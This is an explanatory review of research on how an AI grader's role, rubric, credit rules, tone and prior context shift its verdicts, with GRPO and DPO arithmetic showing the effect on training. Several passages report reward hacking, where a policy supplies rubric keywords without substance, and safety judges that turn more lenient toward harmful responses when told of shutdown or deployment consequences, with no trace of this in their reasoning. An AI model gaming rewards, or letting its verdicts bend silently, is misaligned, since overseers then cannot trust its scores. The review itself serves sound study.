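# How the Role and Rubric Given to an AI Grader Change What Models Learn

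## How does a grader's prompt become a training signal?

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then use reinforcement learning to shape how it answers. The model writes several answers to a question, each answer receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can often produce the score by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. No such check exists for medical advice or a proof in ordinary prose, so many developers use a second language model for these tasks. It reads the question, the answer and some written instructions, then returns a score or a verdict. This second model is the grader (many papers call it a judge or a verifier), and the model in training is the policy. Every score in the next training run depends on the grader's instructions, which a developer can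 rewrite in minutes.

In an early example, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model used a short list of written principles to choose the better of two answers. A preference model learned from those choices, and its scores served as the reward.

More recent work gives the grader a rubric, a written standard that is often a checklist with weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions, each with its own list of 7 to 20 criteria. Its best version beat training on ratings given without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by 7% on multiple-choice science questions. The 7% gain is arguably more reliable, because the model that graded during training also graded the HealthBench answers. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*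 (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) extended rubric rewards to questions written from scientific and technical documents, and *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used them for medical questions and for scholarly questions drawn from survey articles. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied a rubric to the reasoning that comes before a program or a mathematical answer.

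### The parts of a grader prompt

Here is a short invented prompt for grading mathematics:

> You are a strict mathematics examiner. Score the solution from 0 to 7: up to 2 points for the setup, 3 for the main argument and 2 for a justified conclusion. Give partial credit for partly correct work, but no points for a claim without a reason. A solution with 6 points or more passes.

The opening sentence is the role framing, which gives the grader an identity or an attitude and contains no information about mathematics. The list of points is the rubric. The sentence about partly right work is a credit rule, which sets the score for an answer that meets only some of the standard. The last sentence sets the pass mark, the lowest score that counts as a success.

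The prompt doesn't have to include a pass mark. The training code can apply one after the grader returns a number, or it can use the number unchanged. The code can also contain other rules for assigning credit. Bhattarai and colleagues, for example, give the policy's answer zero reward whenever the grader's output does not parse, even though the formatting error is the grader's.

Real prompts mix these parts in different proportions. Bhattarai and colleagues first describe the grader as a "strict, objective academic evaluator", then give it a source passage that the policy does not receive, followed by the criteria, each with a weight, required elements, expected keywords and a scoring guide. Zhang and colleagues assign no role beyond a description of the job, but they give detailed rules for awarding credit. A criterion with several parts counts as met only if the answer meets all of them,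 except that items after "such as" or "for example" need not all appear. In their mathematics prompt, Han and colleagues give the grader an expert role and five dimensions to score from 0 to 10, and warn that a correct final answer can still deserve a low score if the derivation does not support it.

None of these three 2026 papers changed the role while holding the rubric and the credit rule fixed. A successful training run with such a prompt therefore doesn't show how much any one part contributed.

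### Ways for a grader to be wrong

A grader that returns verdicts can accept a bad answer or reject a good one. Leniency is the tendency to make the first error rather than the second. Two standard measures separate these errors: precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that are accepted.

Suppose the policy writes 100 answers, of which 40 are correct. A lenient grader accepts 60 answers, including 38 correct ones, so its precision is 63% and its recall is 95%. A strict grader accepts 30 answers, including 28 correct ones, so its precision is 93% and its recall is 70%. Training with the lenient grader teaches the policy to imitate 22 incorrect answers, while training with the strict grader teaches it to avoid 12 correct ones.

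Once a policy adapts to its grader, it can begin reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the task better. If a rubric lists expected keywords, a policy might learn to supply them without the substance. This is hard to detect from the training run alone. Bhattarai and colleagues report that their policy's score on unseen rubric questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, with the same grader model used in training and testing. On four benchmarks with fixed answers, the average gain was about 5 points. The tasks differ, so the gap between these gains does not prove reward hacking, but the researchers acknowledge that the rubric score cannot rule it out. They also report only one training run and do not estimate how much the result would vary across runs.

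### From scores to updates

Two common methods turn grades into changes in the policy. One uses only which of two answers was graded higher, and the other uses the scores themselves.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a policy on pairs of answers without first building a separate reward model. Each pair consists of a preferred and a rejected answer to the same question. Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares the policy with a frozen reference model, normally the policy's own starting point. Write d(y) for the logarithm of the policy's probability of answer y divided by the reference model's probability of the same answer. The loss on one pair is then

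loss = −log σ( β × [ d(preferred) − d(rejected) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the policy may drift from the reference model. An update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. It pushes harder on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round.

The method was designed for human preferences, but a grader can replace the human by scoring both answers, with the higher-scoring answer treated as the preferred one. This discards the size of the gap, so a pair scored 7 and 6 is treated the same in training as a pair scored 7 and 1. A pair with equal scores yields no preference.

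Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, works with the scores themselves. The policy writes a group of answers to one question, and the grader scores each of them. The advantage of an answer is how far its reward lies above or below the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A larger advantage in either direction has a stronger effect, but there is a limit on how much one update can gain by shifting probabilities. A penalty also discourages the model from drifting away from the reference model.

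In standard GRPO with one score per answer, every token (a word or word fragment) in the answer receives the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces an unjustified step in a good solution as much as the sound steps around it. Zhang and colleagues designed their method to avoid this by splitting the reward among tokens according to each token's estimated influence on the grader's verdict.

Group sizes range from 8 answers per question in *Grad2Reward* to 16 in *Rubrics as Rewards* and 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. Bhattarai and colleagues sample 32 answers to each of 64 questions, so they have 2,048 answers to grade at every training step. They use a fairly small grader for this and a larger model to write the rubrics beforehand. Their formula also differs slightly, because the average they subtract leaves out the answer being graded. With 32 answers, this increases the magnitude of every advantage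 by about 3% without changing its sign.

### One group of four answers

Suppose the policy writes four solutions to a mathematics problem, and a grader prompted to act as an examiner scores them 2, 4, 6 and 7 out of 7. The 7-point solution is complete. The 6-point solution reaches the same conclusion but leaves one step unjustified.

The mean is 4.75. The standard deviation is about 1.92, using the formula in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), which divides by the group size. The advantages are about −1.43, −0.39, 0.65 and 1.17. Training discourages the two weak solutions and encourages the two strong ones, the complete solution almost twice as much as the flawed one. The table shows the same four solutions under other grading rules.

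| Rule | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Score as given | 2, 4, 6, 7 | −1.43, −0.39, 0.65, 1.17 |
| One point added, no ceiling | 3, 5, 7, 8 | −1.43, −0.39, 0.65, 1.17 |
| One point added, ceiling of 7 | 3, 5, 7, 7 | −1.51, −0.30, 0.90, 0.90 |
| Pass mark of 6 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| Pass mark of 7 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

Adding one point to every score does not change the training signal, because the mean also rises by one point. A grader that is generous to every answer by the same amount can therefore be much more lenient than a human examiner and still train the same policy as a strict grader.

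The same generosity matters when scores have a ceiling. The complete solution's score can't rise, so only the flawed one's does, and both now receive 0.90. The scores in this group no longer reward the policy for supplying the missing justification.

A pass mark of 6 also treats the two solutions alike. With a pass mark of 7, the flawed solution's advantage turns from positive to negative, so training pushes the policy away from it as strongly as from the solution that earned 2 points, even though the flawed proof is nearly complete and the other is hopeless. The higher mark also makes the rewards sensitive to an otherwise harmless constant added to every score. If the grader adds one point to each score while the pass mark stays at 7, the flawed solution passes and the rewards go back to 0, 0, 1, 1.

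Scoring has a similar effect in DPO, where it determines which pairs can be used for training. The original scores yield six usable pairs. The ceiling removes the pair that compares the complete solution with the flawed one, leaving five. A pass mark of 6 leaves four pairs, and the flawed solution appears only as a preferred answer. Raising the pass mark to 7 leaves three pairs, and the flawed solution then appears only as a rejected answer.

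Leniency can also change the order in which solutions rank. A grader told to be encouraging might give the flawed solution a 7 because it reads well and the complete one a 6 because it is terse. GRPO would still encourage both, but it would encourage the flawed solution more. DPO trained on that pair would teach the model to prefer the flawed solution to the complete one.

So leniency changes training when it reorders answers, gives them equal scores or moves them across a pass mark. When GRPO uses raw scores, leniency can also have a milder effect without any tie or reversal. For example, raising only the flawed solution's score from 6 to 6.5 lifts its advantage from 0.65 to about 0.81. Higher average scores under one prompt than another are therefore weak evidence about training. Readers also need to know which answers gained, and whether the training code used the raw score, a comparison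 or a pass mark. The same applies when the reward is a weighted sum over many criteria, since only the differences between the sums affect the policy.

### When every answer gets the same score

Han and colleagues prove the general form of the constant-score result. If every reward in a group has the form rᵢ = c + sᵢ, where c depends on the question but not on the answer, the advantages are exactly those of the sᵢ alone. The constant cancels when the group mean is subtracted, and it doesn't change the standard deviation. Since c may differ from question to question, a grader could score algebra answers too high and geometry answers too low and still produce the same advantages as an even-handed grader, provided it shifted all answers to the same question by the same amount.

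The result does not depend on how GRPO rescales rewards. Rafailov and colleagues show that if two reward functions differ only by a fixed amount for each question, they imply the same preferences between answers. The two functions also lead to the same best policy when training maximizes reward minus a penalty for drift from the reference model.

If all the answers to a question receive the same score, whether 0 or 7, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the grader on that question, although the drift penalty can still pull it back towards the reference model. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations either add a tiny number to the denominator or set the advantage to zero directly.) A grader that accepted everything would therefore give the policy no guidance, but these updates would not teach it to write bad answers.

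Questions whose sampled answers all receive the same reward are a practical problem even with exact checking. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a large reinforcement learning system, reports that as training went on, the policy answered more questions correctly in every sample, so fewer questions in each batch contributed to the update. Its remedy is to keep sampling and discard any question whose answers are all right or all wrong. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) gives the same reason for the filter, explaining that groups with equal rewards shrink the update and make it more sensitive to noise. Filtering fills the batch with questions that do contribute, but it cannot restore a distinction that the grader failed to make. If a lenient grader passed one complete answer and seven flawed ones, the filter would discard that question just as it would one the policy had mastered.

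Han and colleagues found that a prompted grader's scores saturated. In their system, the policy writes a plan, and a second, frozen model turns the plan into a program. Half of the reward comes from testing the program. The other half is a quality score for the plan multiplied by how much more often the frozen model succeeds with the plan than without it. The quality score normally comes from a model they trained on pairs of sound and deliberately damaged reasoning. For comparison, they prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, to grade plans using the same rubric. It gave 573 of 600 logged plans the top score.

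If top scores occurred independently at that rate, about 69% of groups of eight would contain only top scores. The quality score was then close to a constant multiplier of 1, so the reward could hardly favour a careful plan over a careless one of equal measured benefit. Policies trained this way passed 51.5% of problems across four programming benchmarks, compared with 54.9% with the specially trained scorer and 52.3% with the program tests as the only reward. The comparison covers one policy model, and the two scorers differ in more than saturation, so the 3.4-point gap does not isolate the effect of saturation. The result does show that a detailed rubric in the prompt does not guarantee scores that distinguish between answers.

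Dividing by the standard deviation also makes GRPO sensitive to small grading errors when the scores in a group are nearly equal. Bhattarai and colleagues warn that inconsistent grading becomes noise in the advantages, especially in such groups. If a grader gives three of four equally good solutions a 7 and mistakenly gives the fourth a 6, the fourth receives an advantage of −1.73, a stronger push than the one against the 2-point solution in the example above. The advantage would be the same if the error were only a tenth of a point.

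## Does giving the grader a role change how lenient it is?

A role adds no information about the question or the answer, so an ideal grader would return the same verdicts with or without one. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether five small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this. They graded answers from two models, one of which, LLaMA-3.1-8B, was also a grader. Each of the two had answered 32,412 questions from eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning, which gave 64,824 answers to grade in each configuration. A program determined which answers were right by comparing them with the known correct answers.

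Each grader marked every answer correct or incorrect, both without a role and under each of six roles. It saw the question, a reference answer and the answer under review, with instructions to ignore the reasoning and look only at the final answer. The researchers ran everything twice, once with a 10-token limit, which left room for a one-word verdict, and once with an 8,192-token limit, which let the grader reason first.

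The strict role is a highly critical academic reviewer who penalizes vagueness and missing steps and lowers the score when unsure. The lenient role is a supportive teacher who looks for the core idea, gives partial credit, forgives minor errors and rewards effort. The other four are an industry professional, a logician, a safety auditor and a judge of helpfulness. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last column is the gap between the best and worst of the six roles.

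| Grader | Reply | No role | Strict | Lenient | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | One word | 86.79 | 86.67 | 76.59 | 10.49 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Reasoned | 83.70 | 78.34 | 81.26 | 6.15 |
| Phi-4-mini | One word | 88.22 | 86.86 | 86.93 | 1.06 |
| Phi-4-mini | Reasoned | 87.61 | 75.70 | 86.51 | 11.74 |
| Qwen3-4B | One word | 87.56 | 89.02 | 89.71 | 1.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reasoned | 87.81 | 87.71 | 87.79 | 0.30 |
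| Phi-4 | One word | 89.55 | 89.80 | 89.33 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4 | Reasoned | 87.17 | 87.26 | 85.90 | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-14B | One word | 89.51 | 89.38 | 89.40 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasoned | 87.93 | 87.75 | 88.01 | 0.49 |

The two notable drops were about 10 points for LLaMA-3.1-8B in the lenient role when it answered in one word, and about 12 points for Phi-4-mini in the strict role when it reasoned at length. According to Laddha and colleagues, LLaMA began accepting wrong answers that came with plausible reasoning. They suggest that, because a verdict of correct or incorrect doesn't allow partial credit, the model judged whether the attempt was reasonable instead of whether the answer was right. Phi-4-mini made the opposite error and second-guessed correct answers.

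The researchers also suggest that reasoning lets a role influence the verdict more. The ranges for Phi-4-mini, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B did grow when the models reasoned, but those for LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B shrank.

### What a stable accuracy can hide

Laddha and colleagues conclude that their best graders resist manipulation by role. Their evidence is the range of results across roles, which leaves out the prompt without a role. Compared with that prompt, all six roles raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B's one-word verdicts, by 0.8 to 2.2 points, and lowered Phi-4-mini's, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Part of the effect therefore comes from adding any role at all. The omission hardly matters for Qwen3-14B, since no role changed its one-word accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

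A bigger problem is that accuracy counts false acceptances and false rejections together. Without a role, Qwen3-14B got about 6,800 one-word verdicts wrong. False acceptances made up 60 to 65% of the three best graders' errors, and at that rate Qwen3-14B would have made about 4,250 of them. If a lenient role led it to accept 1,000 more correct answers and 1,000 more wrong ones, its accuracy would stay at 89.51%, but false acceptances would rise by almost a quarter, and a policy in training would receive credit for 1,000 more wrong answers.

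Laddha and colleagues report only accuracy for each role, so their figures can't rule out such a swap. But accuracy varied by only 0.08 points, or about 52 verdicts, across six quite different roles, so any swap would have had to cancel out almost exactly in each. Qwen3-14B was probably stable on this task.

In another study, however, graders with similar accuracy differed widely in leniency. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares 60 grader designs whose accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%. On a subset of near-agreement items, the rate of lenient verdicts ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Those figures compare models, not roles, but they show that high accuracy reveals little about how a grader treats borderline answers.

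The task in SLMJury also gave a role little opportunity to affect the grades, because the graders had a reference answer, were told to ignore the reasoning, and mostly had to decide whether two final answers matched. Developers most need model graders for tasks where no such comparison is possible. The graders were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the study included no commercial model.

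### Attitude and credit rules

The strict and lenient roles in SLMJury combine an attitude with rules for penalizing missing steps or giving partial credit, and these rules change the grading standard itself. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) separated the attitude from the rules and included large commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

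The AI graders marked two university exams, one in computer vision (570 students, 35 points) and one in machine learning (1,038 students, about 65 points). Two people had already graded every submission, and the researchers measured a model's error as its average distance from the mean of the two human marks. For comparison, the two human marks differed by 2.61 points on average in the vision exam and by 5.13 in the machine learning exam.

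The default prompt described a "strict but fair" teaching assistant. The harsh prompt described a "HARSH" one. It also required the lowest defensible score for work that was incomplete, faulty or at odds with the rubric, and no partial credit for work that did not run.

On the vision exam, the harsh prompt raised GPT-5.5's error from 2.43 to 4.43 points, Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 1.86 to 2.75. On the machine learning exam, the errors of GPT-5.5 (3.54 to 3.70) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (3.40 to 3.67) barely changed. Open-weight models did much worse. On the vision exam, 14 of the 17 ended with an error above 8 points, and three of those gave nearly every student zero. Model size did not predict which models would fail.

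The researchers then tested the parts of the harsh prompt separately on three open-weight models. The opening description alone changed the error by less than 2 points. With both rules, the error rose to between 20 and 26 points. The ban on partial credit alone made two of the three models give almost everyone zero. In another test, on five models, the researchers kept both rules and changed only the adjective, using "strict", "rigorous" or "fair". This changed the error by about 1 to 2 points in no consistent direction. Mistral-Small-24B, when described as "fair" but given the harsh rules, still missed the human marks by 25 points.

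So the collapse came almost entirely from the credit rules, not the attitude. Still, the attitude's effect of up to 2 points is not negligible on an exam where two human graders differ by 2.6. Habibullah and colleagues ran the full decomposition only on open-weight models, so it is unclear whether the attitude or the rules changed GPT-5.5's grading. The graders also could not execute the students' code, so they had to guess whether it ran when applying the ban.

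Like accuracy, average error does not show whether a grader marks too high or too low. On the machine learning exam, the harsh prompt reduced the error of 7 of the 17 open-weight models. Most models had marked that exam too generously under the default prompt, and the harsh prompt partly corrected this. GPT-5.4 had marked the vision exam 4.45 points too low on average, and a lenient role cut its error from 4.69 to 2.69. The same role nearly doubled its error on the machine learning exam, from 4.30 to 8.30, by making it far too generous. A role that appears to improve a grader may therefore only be offsetting the grader's bias on a particular exam.

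These results matter for training partly because developers use small graders to cut costs, as Bhattarai and colleagues did when they had thousands of answers to grade at every training step. Light fine-tuning is one remedy. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small open-weight models on about 3,900 human-marked exam answers, after which three harsh prompts raised the error by at most 0.32 points. However, they used two exams, both from one university, and ran each configuration once.

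### Grading without a reference answer

Essays and summaries have no single right answer, so a role can influence the score more. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six models grade 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries of news articles on a scale from 1 to 5. The models ranged from Gemma-3-4B to Qwen3.5-27B and included GPT-4o-mini, so none was a frontier model in 2026. All prompts for a task used the same criteria and score descriptions.

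The strict role lowered the AI grader's average essay score from 3.35 to 2.73, while human graders averaged 3.49. It lowered the average summary score from 3.94 to 3.67, compared with a human average of 4.29. The lenient role had much less effect, raising the essay average by about 0.09 and lowering the summary average by about 0.06.

As in SLMJury, each role came with its own scoring rules, which may explain why the two roles had such unequal effects. The strict essay grader had to assume that the essay had flaws and could not score a criterion above 3 without specific evidence. The lenient one had to give at least 3 unless it saw an obvious flaw. The plain prompt already produced averages above 3, so a floor of 3 would change few scores, while a ceiling of 3 could change many. For summaries, the plain prompt already asked for a "strict and consistent evaluator", so the comparison there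 probably understates the effect of strictness.

The strict role hardly changed how well the graders' rankings agreed with human rankings. The rank correlation went from 0.504 to 0.499 for essays and from 0.458 to 0.447 for summaries. The role could still affect training. GRPO cancels any amount added equally to all answers to a question, but similar correlations don't show that the role shifts all scores equally, since two rankings can agree equally well with human judgment and still differ from each other. The correlations also cover whole collections of texts, while GRPO and DPO depend on the order of answers to the same question. And if the training code applies a fixed pass mark of 3, a drop of 0.6 points in the average essay score could turn many passes into failures.

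Combining a strict and a lenient grader produced scores closer to the strict grader's. Song and colleagues had two copies of the same model, one strict and one lenient, read each other's scores and reasons over four further rounds, then averaged their final scores. The average essay score was 2.90, compared with 2.73 for the strict grader and about 3.43 for the lenient one. When both copies had a neutral prompt, the average was 3.25, so the discussion itself accounts for little of the lower score.

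### Tone and stated consequences

Credit rules confound most of these role experiments. Some researchers have instead changed the wording around a grading task while keeping the standard fixed.

In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, Zhang and Li (2026) varied only how politely the prompt addressed the grader. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rated from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage was to a search query. Humans had also rated all 3,498 query-passage pairs, but the three largest models graded only 40% of them. The 15 prompts used the same rubric and covered five levels of politeness, from rude to deferential, with three wordings at each level.

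Only DeepSeek V4 Flash responded consistently. With a neutral prompt, its ratings averaged 0.54 points above the human ones. Both very rude and very deferential prompts made it stricter, which brought its ratings closer to the human ones and raised its agreement with the human raters from 0.43 to about 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhang and Li read this as a change in severity rather than skill, and note that the same change would have reduced agreement with more generous raters. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the rudest and most deferential prompts changed agreement by at most 0.012.

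One deferential prompt cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's agreement from 0.45 to 0.27, but two other prompts that a classifier rated equally polite had no such effect. SLMJury used only one wording for each role, so its two large drops could be due to the particular phrases as much as to strictness or leniency in general.

The prompt's tone had little effect on the quality of the resulting search rankings, but it did reorder passages. In the worst case, Kendall's tau between the rankings under neutral and altered tone was 0.743, which means that about one pair of passages in eight switched order, assuming no ties. Such reversals would change the preferences that DPO learns from. The rude prompts also discouraged explanations, so the experiment doesn't isolate tone perfectly.

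A prompt can also describe the consequences of the grader's verdict. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) had three open-weight models judge whether 1,520 fixed responses were safe. The baseline prompt described only a helpful assistant. Each of the other three added either that models with low scores would be retrained, that models with low safety scores would be permanently shut down, or that models with high safety scores would be deployed to millions of people.

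The largest change was on subtly harmful responses. DeepSeek-R1-32B flagged 33.1% of them as unsafe under the baseline prompt and 23.3% when the prompt mentioned release to millions. The researchers had expected that prompt to make graders stricter. They searched the model's written reasoning for words about the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgments, so a developer who read it might not notice the prompt's influence.

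The average effect is smaller and less consistent. Gupta and colleagues divided the results from two safety benchmarks into 72 cells, one for each combination of grader, benchmark, response type and stated consequence. They report more leniency or no change in 58 cells, but their detailed tables show 56, with more leniency in 46 and no change in 10. The other 16 show more strictness. Gupta and colleagues also report an average drop in unsafe verdicts of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the grader and consequence, but the detailed results give average drops of 0.3 to 2.6 points. Most of the leniency comes from one benchmark, HarmBench. On the other, WildGuard, two of the three graders gave mixed results.

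The significance test also counts unchanged cells as evidence of leniency and treats all cells as independent, although the three consequences are compared with the same baseline. Cells that became more lenient still outnumber those that became stricter by almost three to one, so the added text probably does affect these graders. The cause is less clear because the text announces a safety audit or a monitoring program as well as a consequence, and the study has no neutral passage of similar length for comparison.

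### Earlier messages in the conversation

*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tests whether earlier work in a conversation changes the next verdict of a grader that checks mathematical solutions for errors. Before reviewing a solution, the grader saw a completed exchange in which it had audited and then repaired a different solution. In the control condition, it saw an exchange of similar length on an unrelated task. The instructions and the solution under review were identical in both conditions.

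The main measure was the false-alarm rate, the share of correct solutions in which the grader reported an error. The audit and repair exchange lowered this rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points in all 15 combinations of five wordings and three models (Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Ministral-3-14B). With reasoning switched on, the two Qwen models made far fewer false alarms even without the exchange, and the exchange lowered their rate by only 1.1 to 1.3 points. This was about the same proportional reduction as with reasoning off.

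Fewer false alarms could mean that the grader had become more skilled or merely more reluctant to report errors. Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of measures. Write H for the share of faulty solutions that the grader flags, F for the false-alarm rate and z for the inverse of the normal distribution function. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [ z(H) + z(F) ]

The first measure, d′, rises when the grader distinguishes better between correct and faulty solutions. The second, c, rises when the grader needs more evidence before it reports an error, which makes it more lenient. For Ministral, the exchange lowered F from 69.1% to 62.6% and H from 96.9% to 95.7%, compared with no earlier messages. This raised d′ only slightly, from about 1.37 to 1.40, and c from about −1.18 to −1.02. c rose in all 15 combinations, and 13 of the increases remained significant after correction for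 multiple tests. None of the changes in d′ did, although the test for d′ was only half as sensitive as the test for c.

Greater leniency improved the grading here because the graders had been too severe. One of the researchers checked 50 of Ministral's false alarms by hand and judged 41 to be plainly wrong. The same shift would make a grader worse if it already accepted too much.

Earlier research suggested a simpler explanation, that a grader's judgments shift to match the tone of the preceding conversation. If so, an exchange in which the grader found an error should make it report more errors. On Ministral, such an exchange instead lowered false alarms by 4 to 6 points more than the ordinary one did. The other two models gave no consistent result on this question, and the researchers do not claim to know the mechanism.

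Direct instructions that pushed strongly towards leniency lowered false alarms by 13.9 points on Ministral, 4.1 on Qwen3.6-27B and 1.8 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, though the last change could be chance. A strong push towards strictness raised false alarms by 12.3 points on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so that model responded much more to pressure to be strict than to pressure to be lenient.

The researchers used these instructions to choose their graders, and they excluded two Gemma models that barely responded to any of them. For one of those models, the audit and repair exchange raised false alarms by 1.6 points. The main finding therefore applies to graders already known to respond to framing, on one kind of mathematical task. A training pipeline that grades every answer in a fresh conversation would avoid this influence, but one that has the same model criticize, repair and grade in a single conversation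 might not.

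## How much do rubric wording and strictness change the verdict?

Rewriting a rubric can change the standard, the words that express it, or both. An early comparison of grader prompts changed both. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model graded its own answers and then learned from the resulting preferences through DPO. The researchers first tried two prompts with five-point scales. One described each score as a level of quality, like the options in a multiple-choice question. The other was additive, awarding points one at a time for separate qualities. With the additive prompt, the model ranked 65.1% of answer pairs the way humans had, compared with less than 27% with the other prompt.

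Random guessing would score higher than 27%, so the weaker prompt probably produced many ties. Ties can't match a human ranking, and DPO can't learn from them. But the prompts differed in both format and content, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered. It also compared graders, not models trained with each prompt.

Two tests can separate these effects. One checks whether verdicts move in the expected direction when a rubric's meaning changes, and the other checks whether they stay the same when only its wording changes. A grader needs to pass both, because one that ignored its rubric entirely would still pass the second.

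*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats one grader with two rubrics as two different evaluators. In the paper's example, a rubric asks only for helpful, factual and clear answers, and a grader using it may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises a 60-day return window when the shop allows 30 days. A more specific rubric could tell the grader to check the reply against the shop's terms.

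### Rewrites that keep the meaning

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) ran both tests on graders that decide whether an AI agent behaved safely. Each grader read a record of the agent's actions and six written safety rules, such as a ban on sharing user data without authorization, then returned a verdict of safe or unsafe. The researchers changed the rules but kept the records the same.

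They used three kinds of rewrite that should preserve meaning. One changed the sentence structure, for instance from active to passive, and another substituted synonyms. The third put exceptions first. For example, a ban on sharing private information without verified authorization began by stating that sharing is acceptable once someone has verified authorization.

Three people compared the rewrites with the originals on six points:

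- the force of the obligation
- the behaviour it covers
- the exceptions
- who has to justify the action
- the default verdict when the evidence is unclear
- how serious a breach must be

A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three people found all six points unchanged. About 97% of rewrites passed the first time, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed. Equivalence is still a judgment, and a lawyer might object to both changes in the published example of a synonym rewrite, which replaces "authorization" with "consent" and "private information" with "confidential data".

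Graders also contradict themselves when nothing has changed, even at temperature zero, the setting that should make their output most repeatable. Weng and colleagues therefore ran every original prompt three times and measured how often two runs disagreed. They subtracted this baseline from the flips that followed a rewrite:

excess flips = share of verdicts that flip after a rewrite − share that flip between identical runs

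The table gives their results in percent. The three middle columns show excess flips, and the last column shows all flips when strict rules replaced lenient ones or vice versa.

| Grader | Baseline | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | Strict versus lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
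| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

After an equivalent rewrite, 7 to 9% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts flipped, but most of that was random variation. Without the baseline, it would look like one of the models most sensitive to wording. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model in the study, showed no more flips than the baseline.

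Weng and colleagues summarize the effect as up to 9.1%, which is DeepSeek's figure for moved exceptions, although their table shows a higher figure of 10.4% for Gemini on sentence structure. The 9.1% figure is more reliable, because when the researchers later repeated the experiment, DeepSeek's figure was 9.5% and Gemini's was only 2.1%. Gemini had also returned malformed output for many records, and its provider may have updated the model between the two runs.

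In one record, an agent republished public-health material on a blog. DeepSeek classified this as safe under the original rules and under the version with changed sentence structure. Under the versions with synonyms and moved exceptions, it classified the same conduct as unsafe, citing copyright. The benchmark's human labels were "safe" under both a strict and a lenient standard.

The size of the effect also depends on the rules. With a second set of safety rules, GPT-5.4-mini's average excess rose from 1.1% to 6.1%, while Claude Haiku's fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. A grader whose verdicts change little when one rubric is reworded may therefore be less consistent with another rubric.

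Even irrelevant text changed some verdicts. When the researchers added version numbers and review notes to the rules, 2.5 to 10.5% of verdicts flipped, depending on the grader. Random variation accounts for some of these flips, but 35 of the 43 went from safe to unsafe, which would be unlikely by chance alone.

A training run normally keeps one wording throughout, so two developers who expressed the same standard in different words might reward a few percent of answers differently. Weng and colleagues trained no models, so their study doesn't show whether models trained with the two wordings would differ.

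### Rules that change the standard

For the other test, Weng and colleagues wrote a strict and a lenient version of the same six rules. Under the strict version, sharing user data was unsafe unless the user had authorized that exact recipient. Under the lenient one, it was unsafe only if there was clear evidence that the user had not authorized the recipient or that the disclosure caused significant harm. They also instructed the grader to choose "unsafe" when in doubt in the strict version and to lean towards "safe" in the lenient one.

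Moving from strict to lenient rules flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts. Of the 516 flips across all five graders, only one went from safe to unsafe.

In Weng and colleagues' data, changing the standard flipped about four to eleven times as many verdicts as the average equivalent rewrite did, even before any correction for random variation. These figures don't support their conclusion that graders respond about as strongly to empty rewording as to real changes of standard and cannot tell them apart. The graders clearly followed the intended change, though most of the smaller graders were also somewhat sensitive to wording.

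Even a flip in the right direction can be a mistake. The benchmark gives each record a strict and a lenient human label, and the two labels agree for 150 of the 200 records in this test. But the four smaller graders flipped 30 to 68% of their verdicts on these records, compared with 34 to 78% on the 50 records where the labels differ. Claude Haiku's flip rates were nearly the same for the two groups, at 31% and 34%.

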